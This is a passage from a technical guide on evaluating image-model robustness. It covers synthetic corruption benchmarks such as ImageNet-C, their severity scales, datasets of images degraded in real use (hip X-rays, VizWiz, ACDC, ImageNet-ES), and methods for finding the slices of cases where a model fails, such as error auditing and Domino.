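On the usual 0–255 scale, a PSNR of 27.5 dB corresponds to a typical difference of about 11 per pixel, and 20.8 dB to about 23. The image-quality version leaves the picture unchanged at severity 1 and only reaches ImageNet-C's mildest level at severity 3. A model that passes at severity 3 in the image-quality version may therefore have been tested on much less blur than a model that fails at severity 3 in ImageNet-C.

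The severity levels are not always in order either. ImageNet-C's elastic transform changes the image more at severity 2 (12.8 dB) than at severity 5 (18.2 dB). One of the camera faults, failed gamma correction, is mildest at severity 2. A dip or rise in the middle of a degradation profile may therefore come from the corruption rather than the model.

The measurements also point to possible faults in the software. Five of the 24 image-quality distortions, including impulse noise, have a PSNR of 50 dB at every severity, which suggests that they barely altered the images. A detector would pass such a test easily and look robust. JPEG compression in the same collection has a PSNR of 4.9 dB at its mildest level, which would mean a typical error of about 145 per pixel. Ordinary compression does much less damage, and ImageNet-C's version stays between 24 and 28 dB. A mistake in how the program scales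 or stores pixel values seems more likely. Before trusting a corruption test, a team should look at some of the images and check how much they have changed.

Becker and colleagues then ran YOLOv10-m, a recent object detector, on all the corruptions. At the same nominal severity, ImageNet-C's corruptions generally reduced its performance more than the image-quality distortions did. Becker and colleagues' explanation is that ImageNet-C's corruptions are meant to be hard for models, while the image-quality distortions are meant to span differences that people notice. That is plausible, but some of the image-quality distortions leave the image almost untouched, which must also have contributed to the difference.

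PSNR does not measure how difficult an image is. Fog and Gaussian noise at severity 5 have similar PSNR values, 11.8 and 10.6 dB, but the noise is much further from the original on LPIPS (0.66 against 0.40 for fog), which compares images by the features a trained neural network extracts from them. Becker and colleagues therefore use their measurements to describe each corruption, not to predict how well a model will do.

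A scale can also stop too early. Becker and colleagues report that some detectors remain fairly stable over the five standard levels and then deteriorate sharply beyond them. They propose extending a scale in equal steps of *measured* change, though most existing programs cannot go beyond their own level 5. If a profile is still flat at the last level, the team has not found the model's limit.

### Choosing corruptions for a particular use

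ImageNet-C was designed for photographs of single objects, and other tasks need different corruptions or different handling of the labels. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to detection, where the model draws a box around each object. Most corruptions leave the boxes valid, but an elastic transform moves the object while the reference box stays in place.

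Suppose the transform shifts a 40 × 40 pixel object by 8 pixels along one axis. A detector that finds the object perfectly will draw a box that shares 32 × 40 = 1,280 pixels with the original label, out of 1,920 that the two cover together, an overlap of 0.67. The main score for COCO, a widely used detection dataset, averages over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and this box would pass only four of them. Teams should either move the labels with the image or leave such corruptions out of detection tests.

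For driving, the corruptions need to resemble what happens to a car's cameras. Becker and colleagues took their system faults from *Benchmarking Object Detection Robustness Against Real-World Corruptions* (2024), including a damaged focus motor, faulty white balance and memory errors. Some of these faults made the detector fail abruptly, which the usual noise and blur did not reproduce well.

A simple fog algorithm can put the same haze over a nearby cyclist and a distant lorry, although real fog hides the lorry first. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) makes such effects more realistic by using the distance to each part of the scene. Its fog thickens with distance, and its defocus blur depends on how far an object is from the plane of focus.

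Medical images can degrade in ways that photographs do not. An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, which software converts into a picture. If the patient moves during the scan, some measurements come from one position and some from another, and faint copies of the anatomy can appear across the image, which ordinary motion blur does not produce. A developer can imitate the effect of the patient's movement by converting a clean image back into frequencies, replacing some of them with those of a slightly shifted copy, and turning the result into a picture again.

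MedMNIST-C collects corruptions for the small biomedical image sets known as MedMNIST. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero took a simpler approach, applying the same five corruptions to seven of those sets: noise, blur, changed brightness and contrast, JPEG compression, and blanked-out patches. Using the same corruptions throughout makes it easy to summarise results across blood cells, chest X-rays and skin lesions. However, some of the corruptions may be unlikely for a given type of image, while damage typical of that type is missing.

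In *DeepBench*, the testing framework by Koddenbrock and colleagues, the user describes the images and the task, and the language model GPT-4o picks suitable corruptions from a list of 16 operations. The team queried the model ten times for each of six fields of use and kept the corruptions it chose in most runs. For example, it picked clouds for satellite images and never picked rain for medical ones.

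They checked these choices against their own short lists of operations that were obviously suitable or unsuitable for each field, and found no violations. This test is fairly weak because it shows that GPT-4o avoids absurd choices, but not that it finds the damage that really occurs. GPT-4o also could not propose anything outside the list it was given. The prompt asked for ways to vary *training* images rather than for likely damage. As a result, GPT-4o recommended mirroring pictures of faces, which makes the data more diverse but does not degrade the images.

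The results still support choosing corruptions separately for each use. Koddenbrock and colleagues compared several versions of CLIP with the same baseline version. One built on the convolutional network ResNet-101 was much worse than the baseline on medical images, with an mCE of 1.61, but better on manufactured parts, with an mCE of 0.83. A version that accepts images 336 pixels wide instead of 224 had a lower mCE than the baseline in all six fields. In the medical task, the models only had to tell apart eight kinds of image, such as knee X-rays and breast ultrasound. Koddenbrock and colleagues did not test vision-language models that write free text, whose answers depend heavily on the prompt.

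DeepBench also includes a measure that needs no labels, the *label flip rate*, which is the share of corrupted copies for which the model's answer differs from its answer for the clean image. In the tests, flips rose as accuracy fell, with correlations between −0.75 and −1.00. A team could therefore use the flip rate to decide which images in a large unlabelled set an expert should examine. The flip rate cannot replace accuracy, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a flip rate of zero.

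### Order and combinations

A corruption can affect a model very differently depending on whether the team applies it before or after resizing the image. Suppose a photograph is 896 pixels wide and the model needs 224. If the program shrinks the photograph by averaging, each new pixel combines 4 × 4 = 16 old ones. Averaging 16 independent errors divides their standard deviation by √16 = 4, so noise with a standard deviation of 20 in the photograph falls to 5 before it reaches the model. If the team adds the same noise after shrinking, the standard deviation stays at 20.

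Swingler resized his images before corrupting them, so changing one pixel changed only one pixel of the model's input. Da Silva and colleagues corrupted the CIFAR images first, and their networks then enlarged them sevenfold in each direction, which spread every damaged pixel over a much larger area. Either order is acceptable for comparing models under the same conditions, but to imitate a real system, the team should apply each corruption at the stage where it would occur. For the melanoma clinic described earlier, this means adding sensor noise and the camera's compression before the program crops and shrinks the photograph.

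The order also matters when corruptions are combined. Blurring an image after adding noise smooths away part of the noise, whereas blurring it first leaves the noise at full strength. Lens blur arises before sensor noise, so blurring first is right for simulating an out-of-focus camera. Adding noise first is right for simulating software that smooths a noisy picture. Becker and colleagues recommend that developers always state the order, the program they used and its severity settings.

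Testing every combination is impractical. Applying 19 corruptions one at a time, at five severities, gives 95 versions of each image, and ordered pairs of different corruptions would give 19 × 18 × 25 = 8,550. Drawing combinations at random covers a wide variety but makes it harder to tell which corruption caused an error. For a test of known failure modes, it seems better to choose a few combinations of corruptions that share a cause. A dim room, for instance, leads to both noise and a longer exposure, which makes motion blur more likely. A model might tolerate noise or blur alone but fail when they occur together.

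### Realistic severities and readable labels

A profile shows how much damage a model can tolerate, but the team also needs to know how much damage to expect. It can find out by measuring a sample of images from the intended setting. Image files often record the exposure time and contain the compression settings, and a program can estimate noise from patches that should be uniform. Becker and colleagues point out that image-quality measures that need no original could replace PSNR, which requires a clean one.

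Suppose the clinic finds that the standard deviation of the noise is 4 in a typical photograph, exceeds 12 in 5% of photographs, and exceeds 20 in 1%. The developers could use 4, 12 and 20 as their severity levels, and add a higher one to find the point of failure. If the detector starts missing melanomas at 15, between 1% and 5% of photographs are at risk, and the problem needs attention. If it starts missing them only at 40, the developers can probably spend their time on something else. They could not draw either conclusion from a result such as "fails at severity 3".

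Testing with synthetic corruptions relies on each image's label staying correct, but severe corruption may remove the visible evidence for that label. The crop-disease set, for example, includes flea beetle damage, which appears as holes one or two millimetres across. Even on clean images, seven of the model's nine errors in the main test were wrong predictions of this class, mostly for healthy leaves with small marks. Strong blur could erase the holes. The plant would still be damaged, but no expert could tell from the photograph, so counting the model's answer as an ordinary error would confuse a weakness of the model with a lack of information.

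To check for this, the team can show experts a sample of degraded images at each severity, in random order and without the original labels. The experts should be able to answer "cannot tell", and they should not see the clean version first, since they might remember it. If plant pathologists still recognise 95% of the diseases at severity 3 while the model recognises 67%, the model is failing to use information that is still in the image, and more training may help. If the experts do no better than the model at severity 5, results at that level mainly show how the model behaves when the image no longer contains enough information to identify the disease.

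## Starting from images degraded in real use

The melanoma clinic's developers could start with photographs that were degraded in actual use. If they instead measured the noise in the clinic's photographs and added the same amount to clean ones, they would test only the faults they had thought to measure, one or two at a time.

Real faults often occur together, as in the family doctor's photograph of a mole, and the mixture depends on the setting. In an emergency department, a patient with a suspected hip fracture may be in too much pain to turn her leg or keep still, so her X-ray is both badly positioned and blurred. A program could imitate both faults on a clean X-ray, but somebody would first have to know that they occur together in this department. Another hospital, with a different machine and routines, would have a different mixture.

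Poor images also tend to show harder cases, which may be the best reason to collect them. Suppose a model misses 4% of obvious fractures and 20% of subtle ones on good X-rays, and blur doubles both rates. Subtle fractures make up 10% of all fractures but 40% of those on blurred X-rays, perhaps because the frailest patients find it hardest to keep still. If the team blurs a random sample of good X-rays, the model will miss 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 40% = 11.2% of the fractures. On the department's own blurred X-rays, it will miss 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 40% = 20.8%. The synthetic test measures the effect of blur correctly but underestimates the miss rate on real blurred X-rays by almost half.

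### Building a set of poor images

Archives often lack the worst images because radiographers repeat failed X-rays, phone users delete blurred photographs, and researchers filter what is left. A team should therefore ask each site to save every image from a fixed period, including the rejects. A rejected X-ray and its repeat show the same patient a few minutes apart, so the team can also compare them to measure the effect of the fault.

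In *Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible artificial intelligence*, Sourlos, Vliegenthart and colleagues (2024) are stricter, writing that benchmark images in radiology must be free of artifacts that make diagnosis impossible. That is reasonable for a set used to compare the accuracy of products. A team looking for failure modes should still keep such images, in a separate group, because the model will score them in the clinic unless something stops it.

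The people who grade image quality should not see the model's output. Suppose that 1,000 X-rays include 100 clearly poor ones, on which the model makes 20 errors, and 800 clearly good ones, with another 20 errors. The remaining 100 are borderline, with 10 errors. Graders who have not seen the output might call half of the borderline images poor, whether or not the model was right about them. The error rate would then be 16.7% on poor images (25 of 150) and 2.9% on good ones (25 of 850). Graders who know where the model failed might call exactly those 10 borderline images poor. The error rate would then be 27.3% on poor images (30 of 110) and 2.2% on good ones (20 of 890), making the model look safer on good images than it is.

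At least two people should grade each image so that the team can see how much the graders agree. Each grader should note what is wrong with the image and, separately, whether a person could make the diagnosis from it, since a badly exposed X-ray can still be readable.

The team should also record the site, the device, the exposure settings and, if known, the cause of the fault. If all the blurred images come from one clinic with an old camera, the blur, the camera or the clinic's patients could explain a high error rate. A team that notices this can look for blurred images from other clinics.

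A poor image often doesn't show enough to be labeled reliably. If a fracture is invisible on a blurred X-ray, a vote among five radiologists will not help much. The team needs other evidence, such as the repeat X-ray, a later CT or MRI scan, or the surgeon's findings. For lung nodules, Sourlos and colleagues prefer a biopsy to clinical observation and mention two years of follow-up as a way to confirm that a nodule is benign, but data sets often lack both. Using only the patients who have such evidence would create a new bias, because doctors order more scans when they suspect a problem. It seems better to keep the other patients and mark their labels as less certain.

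### Hip fractures, blind photographers and bad weather

Gao, Soh and colleagues (2023), in *Application of a deep learning algorithm in the detection of hip fractures*, developed a detector using 40,203 pelvic X-rays from one hospital in Singapore. They did not exclude X-rays for poor image quality, other fractures or metal implants, although earlier studies often had. For the reference labels, they combined readings by specialist radiologists with the original reports and, where available, the reports of later scans.

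The final test used 3,761 X-rays from the emergency department that had not been cleaned up, 463 of them with a hip fracture. The model found 436 of the fractures (94.2%) and correctly identified 96.3% of the X-rays without one. Its AUC was 0.990, about the same as in large studies that had been more selective.

However, Gao and colleagues did not report results by image quality. If 23 of the 463 fractures (5%) were on poor X-rays, the model could have missed all 23 and still found 94.2% overall. They did report results for X-rays with an implant, on which the model found 87.5% of the fractures (28 of 32), compared with 94.7% on the others (408 of 431). With only 32 cases, the true figure for implants could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 95%, so the difference may be due to chance. All the X-rays came from two systems by the same manufacturer, so the study also cannot show how the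 model would perform on other equipment.

The study gives an idea of how much work a field set takes. If 3% of the X-rays were poor, and fractures were as common on those as on the rest, the test set would contain only about 14 fractures on poor X-rays. Finding 50 such fractures would take around 13,500 X-rays.

Faults are much more common in photographs taken by blind people, because they cannot check the picture before sending it. For *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018), Gurari, Li and colleagues gathered more than 31,000 questions that blind people had asked about photographs they took with their phones. Bafghi and Gurari (2023), in *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, labelled 8,900 VizWiz photographs for 200 ImageNet classes and ran 100 ImageNet classifiers on them. The classifiers performed poorly on photographs with quality problems. These photographs are unusually close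 to real use because the people who took them needed an answer. But they are a guide to that use only, since a camera on a production line will have other faults.

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) pairs each of 4,006 driving images taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night, with an image of the same place in normal conditions. Annotators could consult the clear image while labelling the degraded one. They also marked areas that were uncertain in the degraded image, so developers can count mistakes there separately. Traffic changed between the two visits, so the pairs do not completely isolate the effect of the weather.

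### Whether robustness to synthetic damage carries over

Since field sets take so much work, developers would like to know whether a synthetic test can predict results on them. Two groups of researchers reached opposite conclusions in 2020.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Models that are more accurate on the standard test set usually do better on new sets too, so they measured *effective robustness*:

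Effective robustness = accuracy on the new set − accuracy expected from the standard set

The expected accuracy comes from a trend line through the results of 78 ordinary models. If ordinary models that score 80% on the standard set typically score 68% on the new one, a model that scores 80% and 71% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

They then asked whether models with high effective robustness on synthetic corruptions also had it on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs other researchers had collected to reproduce the original test set. Among models with special robustness training or extra training data, the correlation between the two was only 0.24. Several did much better than expected on corrupted images but no better than expected on ImageNetV2. Training on larger and more varied data sometimes helped, but at best it cut the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

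However, neither ImageNetV2 nor the other natural sets in the study, which included objects in varied scenes and frames from videos, were sets of degraded images. The results show that robustness to corruptions does not protect a model against new photographs in general, but they do not establish whether it helps with real blur or poor light. Taori and colleagues accept that particular corruptions may predict particular natural changes.

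Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested real blur directly. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs in 100 ImageNet classes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and compared models' errors on them with their errors on the four blurs in ImageNet-C. Two of the training methods they tried alter the training images. *AugMix* mixes simple changes such as shifting the image or reducing its number of colours, while *DeepAugment* passes the image through a second network whose internal values the developers have deliberately disturbed. These are some of the error rates for ResNet-50:

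| Training | Clean ImageNet | Synthetic blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| Larger data set first | 22.4% | 59% | 54.8% |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |

Every method in the table reduced errors on both kinds of blur. DeepAugment combined with AugMix made slightly more errors than standard training on clean images, so higher general accuracy cannot explain its lower error on blur. This answers Taori and colleagues' main concern about such comparisons.

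Hendrycks and colleagues call their findings a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, which seems too strong. The combination reduced errors by 20 points on synthetic blur but only 7 on real blur. AugMix beat training on a larger data set by 5 points on synthetic blur but only 0.4 on real blur, and with 1,000 photographs the smaller difference could easily be chance. Judging by these results, a synthetic blur test can identify a helpful training method but greatly exaggerate how much it will help.

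The two groups' results also agree more than their conclusions suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on shop fronts in North America and found that errors roughly doubled on shop fronts in France, however they altered the training images. Taori and colleagues found that a model trained using DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Altering the training images seems to help when the new images differ in texture or fine detail, and much less when they show different things.

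### Training that resembles the test

The synthetic gains may be larger partly because the training images resembled the test images. Researchers normally remove the test corruptions from training, but similar changes can remain. For example, overlaying slightly shifted copies of a picture produces an effect like motion blur.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured this similarity. For any change t to an image, let f(t) be the average shift it causes in the features that a trained network extracts. The distance between a training method and a corruption is then the smallest value of

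‖f(a) − average f(c)‖

over a large sample of the changes a that the method makes, where the average is over random versions c of the corruption. The nearest change matters more than the typical one because a network can learn from a few similar examples. In one experiment, errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. Across 512 training methods on small CIFAR-10 images, shorter distances went with fewer errors, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

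Mintun and colleagues then chose ten corruptions that were unlike those in ImageNet-C but about equally hard for a ResNet-50 with standard training. These are the error rates:

| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images. Its advantage over standard training fell from 8.8 points on ImageNet-C to 1.1 on the dissimilar corruptions, while that of DeepAugment with AugMix fell from 17.1 points to 9.4. A team that trains on altered images should therefore reserve for testing some corruptions that look different from anything in the training, because it is not enough to leave out of training the corruptions that have the same name as those in the test.

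Mintun and colleagues suggest that the similarity between synthetic and real damage could also explain why the other two studies conflict. Robustness would carry over when the real damage resembles the synthetic damage, and the two studies used different kinds of each. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it on real degraded images.

### Real cameras under controlled conditions

A team can also create real degradation on purpose. Baek, Park and colleagues did this to build ImageNet-ES, described in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024). They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed each one repeatedly, switching the ceiling lights on and off and varying the shutter speed, aperture and ISO (the camera's sensitivity to light). This gave them 202,000 photographs with known labels.

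They fine-tuned ResNet-50 in several ways. Adding DeepAugment and AugMix to more basic alterations raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. In a separate comparison, replacing half the training images with photographs from the studio raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 55.8%.

The first result supports Taori and colleagues, but Baek and colleagues also found that a ready-made ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 61.4% across the manual camera settings, against 50.2% for the ordinary version. They list the better model as trained on a larger data set, so the gain could come from the training methods, the extra data or both. The fine-tuning experiment separates the two, but it used only a small set of pictures and found a loss of just 1.3 points. These results support the conclusion that gains on ImageNet-C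 do not reliably carry over to bad exposure, but it is less clear that these training methods do harm.

The camera settings mattered more than any of the training methods. The ordinary ResNet-50 classified 86.3% of the original pictures correctly, but only 32.2% of the photographs taken with automatic exposure. With the best manual settings, it classified 80.1% correctly. When a model fails on field images, adjusting the camera may therefore help more than retraining.

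Some photographs taken with the best settings were so bright that people had trouble making out the subject, and some taken with the worst settings looked clearer. This is one more reason not to predict a model's errors from how hard an image looks to people. Software may also fail to find the images a model gets wrong. ViM, a program that detects inputs unlike the training data, did better than four others at identifying unfamiliar kinds of object, but on ImageNet-ES it was one of the two worst at separating photographs the model classified correctly from those it misclassified.

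Studio images are an imperfect substitute for field images. A screen gives off light, whereas most objects reflect it. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced a second set, ImageNet-ES Diverse, which uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting, according to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025). Prints are still flat, and photographing and cropping a picture can change it in ways unrelated to light. *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026) addresses this problem with 20 pictures and four additional capture procedures. The average over all settings also gives every combination equal weight, including ones that no sensible photographer would choose, so it is not an error rate for normal use.

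### Settling the question for one application

A studio such as Baek and colleagues' can show what causes errors, as a synthetic test can, but not how often the model will fail in a clinic. To estimate how often it will fail, the team needs a sample of the clinic's own images, though the sample may not reveal which fault caused each failure.

Whether results on synthetically damaged images hold for images degraded in real use depends on the task and the kind of damage, so a general answer is unlikely. A hospital could find out for its own hip X-rays by using rejected images and their repeats. It would run perhaps ten differently trained models on the good repeats, synthetically damaged copies of those repeats, and the rejected originals. The synthetic damage should match the type and measured severity of the faults in the rejects. The labels for all three sets would come from the repeats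 and any later scans.

The hospital would then compare each model's improvement over standard training on synthetically damaged images with its improvement on images damaged in real use. If the improvements are about equal, the synthetic test can replace most field testing for these faults. If the improvements are smaller on real damage but the models rank in the same order, as they roughly did for blur, the synthetic test can help the hospital choose a model but cannot predict that model's error rate. If the ranking changes, the hospital needs field images even to choose a model. The comparison should include some models trained on the test corruptions themselves, so that the hospital can see how much such training inflates the synthetic score.

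These pairs would leave out bad X-rays that nobody repeated, for instance because the patient was too ill. Those could easily include the hardest cases, so the hospital would also need to test the model on a series of consecutive X-rays with none left out.

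## Starting from the model's own errors

After running a model on a consecutive series of X-rays, a hospital can collect the ones the model got wrong and ask a radiologist what they have in common. The best reason to start with the errors is that models often fail where people would not think to look. Someone reviewing a melanoma detector's false alarms can notice that most of the images have ink around the mole, even if nobody predicted that ink would be a problem.

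Reviewing a model's errors also takes relatively little work. If the model is right on 390 of 400 images, the radiologist studies the ten it got wrong and searches the other 390 only for conditions found in those ten. Hospital records are a poor substitute for this review because, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out, clinically important failures do not always correspond to the information available to developers.

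### Why an average can hide a failing slice

A model can perform well on average but fail on one group of cases. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues trace this problem, called hidden stratification, to coarse labels. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers solid and partly solid tumours, both near the centre of the lung and near its edge. A developer who has only that label cannot measure the model's performance on each kind of tumour.

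Their results suggest that a model may perform poorly on a subset that is rare, has unreliable labels or subtle signs, or lacks a feature the model uses as a shortcut. One hip-fracture detector found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. On MURA, a public set of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", another model had an AUC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for worn joints. Only 60% of the worn joints were labelled abnormal, so the model had probably learned from many mislabelled examples.

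Missing a worn joint rarely does much harm. Serious diseases tend to be less common than mild conditions like this, so a model's average performance over all patients can easily hide failures on the patients who most need a correct answer.

### Three ways to find a failing slice

An expert can define a list of subsets before seeing any results and label the test images by subset, a method Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call *schema completion*. This gives an error rate for every subset on the list, and a professional body could agree on a shared list. But the list can omit an important subset, labelling takes a long time, and a new treatment that changes how images look can make the list obsolete.

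In *error auditing*, the expert reads the model's errors and looks for regularities. A radiologist used this method to find the chest-drain problem described earlier, in a model trained on a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays. She noticed that many of the missed cases of pneumothorax had no drain. She then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set for drains and found that 80% had one, so patients with drains dominated the overall AUC. A list of hazards could have led a team to check patients without drains, but could not have shown that the model failed on them. Error auditing is weak because it depends on what the reviewer happens to notice. A rare subset may contribute only one or two errors, which are easy to dismiss as bad luck.

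A program can also search for subsets. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took the features the model computes just before its final answer and applied k-means clustering, which sorts cases into a chosen number of groups around central points. Among the pneumothorax cases, 17% of those in a cluster with many errors had a drain, compared with 84% in a cluster with few errors. A person looking at the two clusters would probably have spotted the difference. On MURA, the method did not help much. Metal hardware appeared in 29% of the images in the high-error cluster and 26% in the low-error cluster, and worn joints appeared in 12% and 8%.

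### The hip-fracture audit

*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) reports an audit that combined labels defined in advance with a review of errors. Liu and colleagues use this audit to illustrate their procedure. The model was trained on 45,786 images of single hips from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. The main test used 200 hips with a fracture and 200 without, drawn from the hospital's emergency patients, and five radiologists read the same images.

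The model's AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for the radiologists. At its score threshold of 0.62, it missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm, for a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 99.5%. A hospital might well have installed it based on these figures alone.

The investigators then tested the model on 81 images from Stanford University Medical Center in California, 40 of them with a fracture. The AUC was still 0.980, so the model still ranked most fractures above most healthy hips. But at the same threshold of 0.62, sensitivity fell to 75.0%, and the model missed ten of the 40 fractures. Reviewing its errors on the Adelaide images could not have revealed that this threshold would work poorly at Stanford. Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 raised sensitivity to 97.4%, with a specificity of 87.8%, but the investigators chose that value after seeing the Stanford results, so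 another hospital would have to find its own.

In the Adelaide audit, the auditors wrote a failure mode and effects analysis and measured the model's performance in subgroups defined in advance by sex, age, and the location and severity of the fracture. They found no obviously unusual behaviour. The model did slightly worse on patients over 80, but so did the radiologists. It did worse than the radiologists only on subtle fractures, with an AUC of 0.964 against 0.982, and there were only nine such fractures.

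A radiologist then reviewed all ten errors and noticed that abnormal bones and joints came up unusually often. She labelled every such case in the 400 images and found six, each with either Paget's disease, which disturbs the internal structure of bone, or a severely deformed head of the thigh bone. The model was wrong on three of the six (50%), compared with 2.5% of all the images. With only six cases, the true error rate could be far from 50%.

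Another error was harder to explain because the model missed a fracture whose pieces had moved well apart. Heat maps indicated that the model relied heavily on the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck, which forms part of a smooth curve in a healthy hip. In this image, the displaced pieces happened to line up in a similar curve. The investigators suggest that such false curves could be a failure mode, but add that they can determine little from one error.

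The investigators excluded 18,981 Adelaide images with metal implants before developing the model, and a program now identifies such images and keeps them from reaching it. That restriction may be sensible, but because the audit included none of these images, it could not show how the model would perform if the program missed an implant.

### Domino: sorting errors automatically

A radiologist can't closely read ten thousand errors. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a three-step program that groups a model's errors and describes each group in words. Researchers call this kind of program a *slice discovery method*.

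A vision-language model such as CLIP converts each image into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that gives the image's position in a many-dimensional space. It also converts phrases into positions in that space, and it is trained to place an image close to phrases that describe it. Photographs of moles ringed with ink should therefore lie close to one another and fairly close to the phrase "purple ink".

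**Grouping.** Domino assumes that each image belongs to one of several groups, and that each group has its own typical embedding, its own mix of correct labels and its own mix of model predictions. For an image with embedding z, correct label y and prediction ŷ, the fit with group j is

P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

where P(j) is the share of images in the group. The program adjusts the groups until they fit the whole data set as well as possible. If γ is 0, only appearance counts, and inked moles that the detector wrongly flagged can end up with inked moles that it correctly passed. A higher γ pulls images with the same kind of error together, but if it is too high, the images in a group may have nothing else in common.

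To describe a group of images, Domino averages their embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. For a group of harmless moles with ink, this removes most of what is typical of harmless moles and leaves mainly the ink. Domino then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches the remainder.

To measure how well this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a known slice on which a model did badly. They created these slices by making a subgroup rare, linking the label to some other feature, or giving a subgroup wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the phrase it ranked first as a description was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of tests, depending on how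 the slice was created.

So Domino missed almost two thirds of the slices, even though every test contained one. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security, and that they still need ordinary tests on representative, accurately labelled data.

A much simpler method also beat Domino's grouping step on slices where the label was linked to another feature. It only sorts images by correct label and prediction, which puts all the false negatives in one group and all the false positives in another. This makes sense because if a model detects pneumothorax by relying on the presence of a drain, most of its false negatives will be patients without one. A team should look through its false negatives and false positives before trying anything more elaborate.

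### Describing failures without reading every image

Domino needs correct labels, which a team often lacks for new images. *What could go wrong?* (Csurka, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's confidence instead. It splits the images into "hard" ones, where the model's confidence is low, and "easy" ones, where it is high, and clusters each set separately. It then compares each hard cluster with the most similar easy one and looks for sentences that fit the hard cluster better, choosing only from a supplied list. If both clusters show city streets but only the hard one shows rain, "an image taken in rainy weather" is a candidate explanation.

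Csurka and colleagues then used labelled data to check whether performance was worse on the images each sentence described. They tried this with a model trained on images of clear daytime streets, using the ACDC images of fog, rain, snow and night. The method often picked sentences about fog and rain. These accurately described the hard clusters, but the model's performance in those conditions was not far enough below its average to count as a failure. Its performance at night was low enough to count, but most versions of the method missed this because the nearest easy clusters also contained night images.

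In the more varied WildDash 2 images, fog and rain did count as failures. One likely reason for the difference is that ACDC has so many difficult images that its average is low. Whether a condition is "worse than average" therefore depends on what else is in the test set, so a team should compare a suspected condition with both normal images and the overall average.

Object detectors need a different approach because a single photograph can contain several correct detections and several errors. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) embeds each detected or missed object together with its surroundings, clusters the errors, and uses language models to explain each cluster. Users can also create slices by typing a description or selecting an area on a map of the errors. Six engineers who work on driving systems tried it for half an hour each. For a car detector, it produced 13 slices, including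 one of airport scenes in which the detector had mistaken trucks and aeroplanes for cars. One engineer noticed that some of the supposed errors in that slice were cars that the human annotator had missed.

Another engineer suspected that snow was a problem and searched for it. The resulting slice had five false alarms and eight missed cars. Its precision (the share of detections that were correct) was 0.38 and its recall (the detection equivalent of sensitivity) was 0.27, compared with about 0.80 and 0.78 for the detector overall. These figures exaggerate the problem because of how VISLIX builds such a slice. It searches for "snow" in the written explanations, which exist only for errors, and then adds correct detections only if they closely resemble one of those errors. The slice may therefore leave out cars in snow that the detector found easily. To test whether snow is a problem, the engineer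 would need every snowy image, including those the detector handled correctly.

The written explanations can also be wrong. VISLIX attributed a dog detector's errors to confusion with towels and pillows, but more likely these objects hid part of the dog. The engineers mostly liked the tool, but Yan and colleagues did not measure whether it led them to correct conclusions. Yan and colleagues also retrained a person detector on images resembling eight slices the engineers had saved, which raised its mean average precision, a standard detection score, from 75.4% to as much as 78.8%. The same extra training without those images lowered the score to 72.7%, so at least some of the slices must have pointed to useful training images.

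Later and parallel work tries to make the explanations more reliable. *PRIME* (2023) reverses the order to avoid incoherent descriptions. A program first tags what is in each image, then looks for combinations of tags on which the model does badly. Tags are easy to understand, but relations such as a bicycle partly hidden behind a car are hard to describe with them. In *GH-ESD* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues use language models to propose more complex hypotheses about when object detectors fail. A vision-language model scores how well each object fits a hypothesis such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and the program keeps the hypothesis only if errors become more frequent as the score rises.

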